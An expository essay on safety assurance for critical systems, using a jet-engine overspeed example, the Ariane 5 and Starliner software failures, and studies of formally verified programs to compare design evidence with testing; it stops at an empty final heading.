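# Why Safety Assurance Needs Both Sound Design and Testing, from Aircraft Software to Machine Learning

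## What design assurance and testing each show

Safety assurance means giving regulators, operators and the public good reason to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. It matters most for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where a failure can kill. One broad kind of evidence comes from how engineers specified, designed, reviewed and analysed the system, and the other comes from running the system and observing its behaviour. Aviation has used both for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

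That vocabulary is easier to learn from a small example, such as a program in a jet engine that cuts off the fuel when the rotor turns too fast.

### The safety assessment

Before anyone writes the program, engineers carry out a *safety assessment* to work out what could go wrong with the engine, how bad each failure would be and how rare they must make it. The failure that matters here is a burst rotor. An engine's casing can hold a single broken blade, but nobody expects it to hold a fractured disk, the heavy wheel that carries the blades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore ranks such escaping debris as a "hazardous" engine effect. Under the FAA's *Guidance Material for 14 CFR § 33.75, Safety Analysis* (2007), a manufacturer must predict that hazardous effects will occur no more than once in ten million engine flight hours. Losing thrust, with no other consequence, counts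 as "minor" because the agency assumes at this stage that the aircraft can still fly under control, so our program accepts a loss of thrust to prevent a burst rotor.

Overspeed protection can itself fail, so in *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014), the FAA asks that an uncontrolled overspeed require at least two independent faults, one that drives the speed up and another that disables the protection. This combination should occur less than once per 100 million engine flight hours, and the protection alone should fail less than once per 10,000 hours. The rule also requires a means of testing electronic protection at least once every time the engine starts and stops.

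Simple arithmetic explains the last demand. If the protection fails at a rate of λ per hour and a self-test runs every T hours, the protection will have failed undetected for an average fraction λT/2 of the time. With λ at 10⁻⁴ and a test every two hours, that fraction is 10⁻⁴. The main control can then run away as often as once in ten thousand hours, and the rate of runaways without working protection is still only 10⁻⁸ per hour. With a test only every 200 hours, the fraction rises to 10⁻², and the main control would have to be a hundred times more reliable to keep the same overall rate.

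*Analysis* means reasoning about a design or a program without running it, and ranges from calculations like this one to machine-checked proofs. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. The FAA warns manufacturers not to overlook designs in which the valve that meters the fuel and the valve that shuts it off can fail in the same way. In those designs a single fault can cause both failures, so multiplying the two rates gives a meaningless number.

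The arithmetic also covers only parts that break. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) distinguishes a failure, after which a component no longer works as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A wrong number in the code is in every engine of that type from the first day, and it has no failure rate to look up in a parts catalogue.

For errors, regulators instead adjust the rigour they demand of development, called the *assurance level*. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have, from A, where it could be catastrophic for the aircraft, down to E, where it would not affect safety. (The FAA's severity scales for whole aircraft and for engines are separate, though they share some terms. On the aircraft scale, a catastrophic condition must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause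 it.) Software for turbine engines normally needs Level A. A failure would usually stop only one engine, but every engine on the aircraft runs the same program, so one error could take the thrust from all of them at once.

### Down the V and up again

Engineers often draw the development of such a system as a V. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, places requirements and design down the left side of this *V-model*, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right side.

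For the overspeed program, the top left holds a requirement on the aircraft and its engines that no disk may burst. One level down, the engine needs a protection system, separate from the main control, that cuts the fuel. Below that is a software requirement, which might be to command the shut-off valve to close when the measured rotor speed stays above 108 per cent of its rated maximum for 20 milliseconds (the figures are invented). The design then specifies which sensors to read and what to do when they disagree. At the bottom, engineers write the code, following fairly strict conventions. Goodloe explains in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that critical software tends to avoid recursion and memory allocated on the fly, because engineers need firm bounds on the resources a program will use. They must also show traceability at every step, so that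 the 108 in the code can be traced to the software requirement, and from there to the speed at which the disk would burst.

Most of the *testing* happens on the way up the right side. Testing means running the system, or a part of it, on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A tester first feeds the comparison routine alone with 107, 108 and 109 per cent. Next, the whole program runs on its real computer with simulated sensors. The FAA also expects the software to be tested together with the rest of the control system, on a complete engine or on a rig that simulates the system around it. Flight tests may follow when the engine goes into an aircraft. Each level on the right checks the level at the same height on the left. Manufacturers also test each unit as it leaves the factory. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp lists this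 as one purpose of testing, along with developing the design, verifying it and showing the regulator that it complies.

*Verification* checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, through review, analysis or testing. An example is checking that the valve closes after 20 milliseconds above 108 per cent. *Validation* checks whether the requirements are right and complete for the intended use, including whether 108 per cent and 20 milliseconds are the correct figures for this disk. Usage varies, even in official texts. The paragraph headed "Validation" in the US rule on engine controls is about showing that the control system performs its intended functions.

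In *Aircraft Software Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby places the end of the safety assessment partway down the V, at the requirements for the system or subsystem. Below that point, he argues, the job is to build software that correctly implements those requirements, so the airborne software guideline DO-178B is about correctness, not safety. If the 108 in the requirements is wrong, a program that implements it faithfully will be unsafe.

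Assurance continues once the engine is in service. The self-test still runs at every start or shutdown. The overspeed protection is also, in effect, a *runtime monitor* for the main engine control. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system in use and intervenes or warns if that system leaves stated bounds.

In some industries the developer pulls the evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For our engine, the top claim might be that a burst from overspeed is acceptably unlikely on this aircraft. Claims about the valves, the software and the 108 per cent figure would support it, each backed by its own calculations, review records or test results. A reader who doubts the top claim can then check the supporting claims for a weak one.

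### Two meanings of "design assurance"

Aviation engineers use "design assurance" and "development assurance" broadly, to include testing. The FAA defines development assurance as everything a developer does, in a planned and systematic way, to show with adequate confidence that it has found and fixed the errors in its requirements, its design and the finished product. Testing is one of the main ways to find those errors, so when an engineer says that software has "design assurance level A", the phrase covers its tests too.

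From here on, *design assurance* means only the evidence drawn from how a system was specified, designed, reviewed and analysed, because the broader sense also covers test evidence and so can't be used to compare the two. The narrower sense includes the reviewer's signature on the software requirement and the λT/2 calculation, and would include a proof that the code always closes the valve when the requirement calls for it. It excludes the run on the rig, which is test evidence.

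### What each kind of evidence can miss

Design assurance depends on the requirements, the assumptions and the models being right. Suppose whoever set the 20-millisecond requirement assumed that the rotor would speed up gradually. If a shaft snaps, the turbine loses the load it was driving and accelerates far more sharply, and the valve may close too late. The code would still match the requirement, so reviewers comparing the two would find no discrepancy and a formal proof would succeed.

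Mistakes of this type are common enough that the FAA warns engine makers about hidden design faults, which it typically traces to incomplete or inaccurate requirements. *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008), using DO-178B as its example, argues that certification standards deal almost exclusively with verification and offer no robust way to tell whether the requirements are correct. This criticism seems fair for the software guideline but less so for aviation as a whole, because the process for the aircraft and its systems, one level up, includes validating requirements. Even when validation is required, it is hard to know that no requirements are missing.

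Models have the same weakness, and the US engine rules tie them to physical tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Engine control systems* (2013), a manufacturer may calculate the speed at which a disk bursts instead of spinning one to destruction. But the calculating tool must first have reproduced the results of earlier overspeed tests on similar rotors, and the new rotor must stay within the range of shapes, stresses and temperatures of those rotors. The FAA may also require a test of any assumption about what a failure will lead to.

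Tests are limited in a different way, because they cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose the overspeed program reads two sensors a thousand times a second, and each reading is a whole number from 0 to 4,095. In 20 milliseconds it takes 40 readings, which can combine in 4,096⁴⁰ ways, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. Most of those combinations are physically absurd, and a sensible tester picks cases such as speeds near the speed limit and sensor faults, but these are still a sample. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may suit simple systems. For complex or highly integrated ones, it considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

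A test's value also depends on the conditions it covers and the result it is checked against. A rig that never simulates a snapped shaft cannot expose the 20-millisecond mistake. A tester who takes the expected result from the written requirement will mark a late closure as a pass.

Neither design assurance nor testing directly establishes very small failure probabilities. One engine would have to run for more than 11,000 years to accumulate a hundred million hours. For probabilities this low, the US rule acknowledges that absolute proof is not possible and lets manufacturers rely on "engineering judgment and previous experience combined with sound design and test philosophies". Reviews and proofs assess correctness, which is not a failure rate. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) takes up Littlewood's suggestion to connect the two through the probability that a program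 contains no faults. If the probability that it contains a fault is one in ten thousand, the probability that a fault makes it fail cannot be higher than that. It is harder to justify the estimate of one in ten thousand in the first place.

### Systems that learn from data

Everything so far assumes that a person wrote down the program's behaviour. In a *learned system*, a training algorithm fitted some of that behaviour to data. For example, a neural network can be trained to flag damaged blades in photographs taken inside an engine. Engineers collect photographs as training data, inspectors label each one "damaged" or "sound", and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The engineers hold back other photographs as test data to measure generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs it was not trained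 on. A reviewer can point to the line of the overspeed program that contains 108, but no single weight in the network stands for "a crack this long counts as damage". Each photograph changed many weights, and each answer depends on many weights, so there is nothing to trace that requirement to.

For a learned component, data takes the place of the written requirement. The National Academies describe the training examples as the component's specification, which is inevitably incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then rests on the assumption that an input between two examples should get an answer between theirs. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. The same report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. It would probably have scored well on test photographs from the same collection,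 since they would have had the same snow.

Engineers therefore specify an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a learned component or an automated vehicle is designed to work. For the blade inspector, it might list engine types, lenses and lighting. Writing one is not yet routine. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Europe's aviation regulator makes the concept central to its planned guidelines but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

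A runtime monitor can also help here, if someone can specify what it should check. Goodloe gives the example of a learned autopilot that must stay inside a fixed boundary on the map. The monitor can compare the aircraft's position with that boundary throughout the flight. A monitor cannot check whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because nobody knows how to write a specification for a Persian cat.

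## Ariane 5 and Starliner: flights without a full system test

The snapped shaft in the engine example is invented, but engineers have made the same kind of mistake on real spacecraft. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because its guidance software relied on an assumption about an older rocket's speed. In 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule never reached the space station because it read the time from its rocket too early. Reviewers had checked both systems and testers had run most of the parts, but nobody had run either complete system through a simulated flight before launch.

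### A routine left over from Ariane 4

The new European launcher Ariane 5 made its maiden flight, number 501, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, at about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board, whose July report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to a single number conversion in the inertial reference system.

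An inertial reference system calculates a rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. It sends the results to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running in parallel as a backup. Their software was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

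Part of that software aligns the unit before launch by finding which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. After lift-off its results are meaningless, because it treats the rocket's motion as sensor error. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight anyway, because more than ten years earlier engineers had wanted to be able to halt a countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. This feature was used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that the project hadn't wanted to change software that worked on Ariane 4.

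The failure then unfolded in a few seconds:

1. The alignment routine calculated a figure called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 5 that velocity builds up five times as fast as on Ariane 4.
2. The program converted the figure from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The figure was too large, and the conversion raised an error.
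3. The specification required the unit to report any such error, store a record of it and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine.
4. The active unit, running the same program on the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never happened.
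6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters loose. That triggered the self-destruct system.

This account is about as well supported as accident findings get. The board had the telemetry, the code and the memory contents of both units, which searchers recovered from swamp and savanna near the pad. Simulations also reproduced the failure.

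The engineers had considered the risk of a failed conversion, analysed every operation that could raise this type of error, and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or well within the margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had also jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The code did not include the justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and there was so much other documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

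The shutdown rule made the error fatal because it assumed a healthy backup. Both units ran the same faulty program, so on flight 501 the rule switched off two computers whose hardware was sound. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and recommended that the units keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down. The assumption that failures are random hardware faults is a poor fit for software in general. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of which involved wrong output rather than a program that stopped responding.

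### The test that nobody ran

Testers had subjected the inertial unit to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but they had not run it through the countdown, timing and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. No test bench can reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but they could have put the unit on a turntable to simulate rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight. According to Lions and colleagues, this test would have exposed the fault. It was not done mainly because the unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so the supplier had no requirement to test against.

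A second opportunity came at the project's Functional Simulation Facility. Engineers there ran a large number of closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the simulated rocket responded to the on-board computer's commands and the computer received new sensor data in return. Many real pieces of equipment took part, but software modules stood in for the two inertial units. The original plan had been to use the real units with simulated signals. The project dropped that plan in 1992, for four reasons:

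- The engineers considered the units fully qualified by the earlier equipment tests.
- The electronics that would generate the test signals were not precise enough for checking the accuracy of navigation.
- A model can simulate the various ways a unit might fail, and real equipment cannot.
- The units worked on a cycle of one millisecond and the facility on a cycle of six, which complicated the connection.

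The board accepted all four reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. A system test should also establish whether the whole system works for its particular application, and rough signals would have been good enough for that. Engineers could have demonstrated navigation accuracy separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

The wider test plan made the mistake easier to miss. Each level of testing was supposed to check only what the level below could not, which is efficient but means that later tests may not catch what a lower level missed. The people planning the system tests relied on the equipment tests, which had left out the trajectory. After the accident, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced "overlaps and deliberate redundancy between successive tests" and simulations of real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

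The board wrote that an equipment test "would" have exposed the fault, but said only that system simulations with the real units "could" have. Its best evidence is an experiment in which investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory that flight 501 had actually flown, and the software failed in the same way. Before the flight, testers would have had only a predicted trajectory, but this probably makes little difference, since the board attributed the excessive value to Ariane 5's normal flight path. The starting point of the test matters more, because a run that began after lift-off with the alignment routine switched off would presumably have passed. ESA noted that the simulations had not taken that routine into account.

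### Starliner's clock

Boeing built Starliner under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule made its first orbital test flight, uncrewed, on 20 December 2019. Its Atlas V rocket, operated by United Launch Alliance (ULA), leaves the capsule short of a stable orbit, so Starliner has to fire its own engines about half an hour after lift-off.

A mission elapsed timer controls when this happens. Starliner set the timer by reading the time from the Atlas rocket, which has the correct launch time only after the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, has begun. Starliner read it about 11 hours before launch. NASA attributed this to a coding error. John Mulholland, who ran the programme at Boeing, said in The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* that the software was supposed to read the time only during the terminal count, but that this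 requirement was missing from the software.

After separation, the timer was already hours past the scheduled engine burn, so the software skipped the burn. Controllers in Houston sent the commands by hand, but radio interference delayed them, and the capsule used so much propellant that it could no longer reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days later.

Boeing and ULA had tested the launch together, but they stopped each simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Mulholland said that running the simulation a few minutes longer would have revealed the error. Boeing had divided the mission into segments and tested each separately, partly because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

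Testing a mission in separate segments can miss an error that begins in one segment and causes harm only in the next. Starliner set its clock before launch and first needed it after separation. A test that begins after separation needs a starting clock value, and if the testers supply the correct one, the test won't reveal the fault. Presumably this is why the later segments passed.

Mulholland's claim about the longer test comes from a press briefing, not from a published experiment like the Ariane simulations. It is still easy to believe, because the clock was wrong by 11 hours and the missed burn was the first thing to go wrong after the point where the Starliner simulations stopped. But his account assumes that the joint test started early enough, and with enough of the real software, to reproduce the early reading of the clock.

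### The error found in orbit

While Starliner was still flying, Boeing and NASA checked the other phases of the mission for similar mistakes and found one in the return to Earth. Just before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which holds the main propulsion system, and the module fires its thrusters to move away. For this, the software needs a "jet map" that identifies the thrusters and valves it is commanding. Starliner required one map for the joined spacecraft and another for the module alone, but Boeing had supplied only the first.

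The module could have fired the wrong thrusters and bumped into the capsule, perhaps damaging its heat shield. SpaceNews reported that engineers sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, spoke of the "potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure" in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel* (2020), while Boeing said that the result of the faulty burn was unclear.

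Boeing had tested this part of the software before the flight, but without the real propulsion controller, which was in New Mexico for a test firing of the thrusters. The testers used an emulator to imitate the controller, and the emulator also lacked the right map. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers re-ran the separation sequence with it and identified the problem.

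In this case, a test with the real hardware did find the error, but someone had to think of running it. Jim Chilton, another Boeing executive, doubted that the company would have found the error without the search that followed the timer failure. Even a test of the whole mission would have missed it if it had used the same emulator.

### Eighty recommendations

In March 2020, a joint NASA and Boeing review team listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. By July it had added 19 more after studying the radio problem, for a total of 80. NASA withheld the full list as proprietary to Boeing, but *CST-100 Update* (2020) reproduces a NASA news release that gives the categories with examples.

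| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 | Run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible |
| Requirements | 10 | Check that tests cover all software requirements with multiple logic conditions |
| Process and operations | 35 | Strengthen the list of people who must attend peer reviews and reviews of test data |
| Software | 7 | Correct the code for the timer and the service module's disposal |
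| Knowledge capture and hardware | 7 | Change the approach to independent verification; add a radio filter |

The end-to-end test is the best-known item, and Boeing had not done one before the 2019 flight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). The team also counted 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, GeekWire reported. Even so, testing accounts for only about a quarter of the recommendations, and requirements and process for more than half. (The number of items in a category says little about their importance, and some items belong in more than one.)

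Doug Loverro, NASA's head of human spaceflight, also called the agency's own oversight insufficient in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, later told SpaceNews that the agency had spent more time on SpaceX, the other company building a crew capsule, because SpaceX developed software in a less traditional way. NASA scrutinised Boeing's methods less because they were familiar. A separate NASA review recommended that the agency approve contractors' plans for verifying hazard controls before the tests.

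Boeing ran the long test before the second uncrewed flight. The run began 26 hours before the simulated launch and continued through docking, undocking and landing, according to SciTechDaily. Starliner docked with the station on 21 May 2022. One success does not show which of the 80 changes mattered, and a software rehearsal does not rule out other risks. The capsule's first flight with astronauts had hardware failures, and investigators also found gaps in how its equipment had been qualified for flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

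### Could better requirements or reviews have caught the faults?

A sceptic could reply that these were documentation failures and that testing is the wrong lesson to draw from them. The Ariane 5 trajectory was missing from the inertial unit's requirements. The restriction to the terminal count was missing from Starliner's software, and the second jet map was missing from the documents defining the propulsion controller's interface with the rest of the spacecraft. A careful reader could in principle have found all three omissions without running any software. For Ariane, calculating the horizontal bias from the planned trajectory and comparing it with 32,767 would have been enough.

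Much of this is right, and the investigators said so. Lions and colleagues call reviews "the overriding means of preventing failures" and list the review process among the factors that contributed to the loss. By my reading, only two of their fourteen recommendations are purely about testing.

Most of the other Ariane 5 recommendations concern design and review, such as searching all the flight software for hidden assumptions and using outside reviewers who examine the substance of an argument. NASA's interim findings on Starliner were similar. Bloomberg's *NASA lashes Boeing for Starliner software flaws in test flight* (2020) quotes the agency as saying that breakdowns in the design phase let the defects through "despite their detectability".

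Both projects held reviews. The Ariane reviews dealt with thousands of problems, and peer review was a standard step in Boeing's software process. Ariane engineers had even examined the variable that failed, but reached the wrong conclusion about it. To catch an error like that, a reviewer has to doubt one assumption among thousands, whereas a test of the whole flight can catch it even if nobody doubts the assumption. The Functional Simulation Facility was already simulating the Ariane 5 trajectory, so connecting the real inertial units would have exposed their software to it, regardless of what their specification left out. Similarly, Boeing's engineers could have noticed a simulated capsule failing to fire its engines without suspecting the timer.

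Tests also depend on human judgement. The gap in the Ariane requirements weakened both the reviews and the equipment tests, as with the engine's 20-millisecond requirement. Mulholland said that Boeing's team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to the timer, so it saw no reason to continue the joint test past separation. A fixed rule to simulate every mission from launch to docking helps because the team doesn't have to know in advance which parts of the flight matter.

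These faults were also unusually easy to catch by testing. Each would have appeared on a normal flight, so one realistic run could have been enough to reveal it. Hundreds of runs might miss a fault that needs a rare combination of wind, timing and sensor failure, and analysis is better suited to finding such faults. The Ariane board accordingly asked engineers to verify the range of values that every internal variable in the flight software could take.

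The missing tests look more obvious in hindsight than they did to the engineers, who had to choose among many possible tests with limited time and equipment. In February 2020 Loverro still could not say whether Starliner's software contained two errors or many hundreds. Boeing reviewed about a million lines of code, and by the end of that month it had found a few gaps in testing but no further errors.

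Reuse is a warning sign that engineers can see before a failure. Ariane 5's inertial unit came from another rocket, and Starliner's propulsion controller came from a design for another programme, so everyone involved could have known before launch that the earlier success had been in a different setting. The Ariane board proposed a mandatory statement of each critical device's operating limits to address this. If the inertial unit's statement had included its horizontal velocity limit, an engineer could have compared that limit with the Ariane 5 trajectory before anyone set up a test.

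## Verified software that was then tested

The design evidence for Ariane 5 and Starliner came from reviews and engineering arguments, and some of those arguments were wrong. A mathematical proof can give software stronger design evidence by showing that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows, not just those a tester tries. But researchers have tested or re-examined several programs that came with proofs and found faults in every one, almost all of them outside what the proofs covered.

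### A text formatter from 1969

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program to illustrate a systematic way of programming. It reads words separated by blanks or line breaks and prints them in lines. It must fit as much as possible on each line without exceeding a maximum length, and it may start a new line only where the original text had a blank or a line break. Naur built the program in steps, stating what had to be true at particular points, and argued informally that the result was correct.

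The program had several errors. *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) uses it to illustrate how to choose test inputs, and *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) lists the main errors. The program has no explicit way to stop. If it does stop, it loses the last word unless a blank or a line break follows. Under some conditions it prints extra blanks and line breaks at the beginning. One of Naur's statements about the program is true at the start only if the text begins with a blank or a line break, which the task does not require.

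Another computer scientist, Ralph London, corrected one error and proved several properties of the new version, including that each word it printed was correct. His version halts when there are no more characters to read. If the input is "the cat", with nothing after the final "t", the program collects "the" in a buffer, prints it on reaching the blank, collects "cat" and halts without printing it. London had not proved that the program printed every word in the input.

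An ordinary test with a short sentence could have exposed this. Gerhart adds that it depends on the input device, presumably because some devices end every input with a line break. London himself advised programmers to be fairly confident in a program, for example from testing it, before trying to prove it correct.

The task description caused part of the trouble because it did not specify how the text should end or how to handle two blanks in a row. Goodenough and Gerhart tried to write a better one and concluded that no English description could cover the whole problem without being ambiguous or too long. They also proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but it is difficult to show that a particular set of tests is good enough to do so.

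London's proof, which he wrote by hand, was one of the first published for a realistic program. Today a computer can check every step of a proof, which removes slips in the reasoning. But a computer can check a proof of the wrong property just as easily, so London's kind of mistake is still possible.

### Random programs for eleven compilers

A compiler translates programmers' source code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can put an error into a program whose source code is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) that such a fault could undermine even Airbus's verification of its flight-control software.

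The researchers wrote a tool called Csmith, which generates random programs in the language C. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number that summarises the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault, so the researchers didn't have to work out the correct answer in advance.

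Comparing compilers' outputs works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and gives the compiler a choice in 52 more, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs whose output depends on either kind. The comparison would also miss a mistake that every compiler shared, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong answer.

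Over three years the team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers in the study. Every compiler, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The random programs executed little of GCC's and LLVM's code that the existing test suites had not already executed, yet they exposed bugs that those suites had missed, so executing a line of code once is evidently a weak test of it.

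One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a proof that it translates programs correctly. At the time, the proof did not fully cover CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the source code, and Csmith's programs exposed six cases of wrong code there. In one case, the program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. An unsigned comparison would explain the error, because C then converts −1 to the largest number available. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part of the compiler to include such conversions.

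Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, and a handful of others made the compiler crash. But the team found no bugs in the middle end, which optimises the program, although it had found them there in every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the team could not find wrong-code errors using Csmith.

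This is strong evidence for the proof. The researchers designed Csmith specifically to find bugs in the middle end, and they needed only a few hours to find both crashes and wrong code in each of the commercial compilers. The result applies only to the kinds of program Csmith could generate, which did not include programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion (functions that call themselves).

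### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers often keep copies of the same data so that the service continues if one fails. They follow a protocol, a set of rules about which messages to send and when, to keep the copies consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. These protocols are hard to implement correctly, which makes them good candidates for proof.

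Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and they ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and made calls to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs reported in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in total.

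| System | Specification | Proof tools | Unproved surrounding code | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the surrounding code made servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to survive failures. The researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, even though they looked specifically for them. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its surrounding code.

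Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2 per cent) were in the protocols, with at least one in each system, while 390 (70 per cent) were in single-server storage and management tools. The proofs therefore seem to have eliminated a kind of bug that is difficult but uncommon. The team warns against comparing the bug totals with the 16 they found in the verified systems, because the unverified systems do far more and have many more users to report problems.

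The researchers also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the reasoning core of the proof tools from their search, so the lack of reported bugs there is very weak evidence that none exist.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof that a program or neural network meets its specification always depends on other things working as assumed. Verification researchers call these things the *trusted computing base*. They include the specification, the unproved code around the program, the tools that check the proof, and the operating system and hardware underneath.

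A specification can be too weak. Gerhart admits making this mistake in a proof about a program that generates magic squares, in which all the rows, columns and main diagonals have the same sum. She forgot to require that an N-by-N square contain each number from 1 to N² once, so a program that fills the square with zeros would also have been "correct". She had heard of a professor who left out the same requirement when setting this task, and of a student who handed in the all-zero solution.

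IronFleet's specification had a gap that was harder to see. It did not require the servers to carry out a request only once if the network delivered it twice. The servers did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines of code, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved not to include this guarantee. A user could easily have assumed that the proof covered it.

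The code around a proved component can also break the proof's assumptions. The proved part of Verdi relies on a *shim layer*, a thin layer of unproved code, to use the network and the disk. The shim layer was written to handle client requests that arrive in one piece, so the server crashed when one arrived in parts. The layer also erased its old saved copy of the data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as they had specified, but UDP does not behave that way.

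The gap is wider when the proof covers only a design and programmers write the code by hand. Many teams have done this with Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. The testing company Antithesis argues that the resulting code is only as solid as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, "whether humans or LLMs" (large language models). Antithesis has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. Verdi avoids this particular gap by automatically translating its proved code into a runnable program.

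Errors in the proof tools can be worse, because they can make a failed proof look like a success. IronFleet's download included a 64-bit prover, the program that does the mathematical reasoning, with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build tool read only the first of two messages and missed the second, which reported the crash. So it accepted any program as verified, even one containing a statement that was false by definition, and built it without a warning. A separate bug made the verifier report no errors when a user interrupted it.

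Finally, a proof depends on a description of the machine. CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction's memory offset. The compiler produced an offset of −44,432, below the minimum of −32,768. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. Ariane 5's guidance software failed when a number exceeded the upper limit of the same 16-bit range.

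Verdi had no such protection against running out of memory. When a server had been offline, the leading server listed the log entries that server had missed, using a recursive function that called itself once for each entry. Each call used memory, so the leader ran out and crashed when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The returning server could then crash the others one after another. Programmers of critical software tend to avoid recursion, and doing so here would have prevented these crashes.

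Fonseca and colleagues count this bug among the 11 in the surrounding code because the proof did not cover memory use. But the function that crashed was generated from proved code, so the zeros in the last column of the table mean only that the proved code never gave a wrong answer in these tests.

### Testing the assumptions

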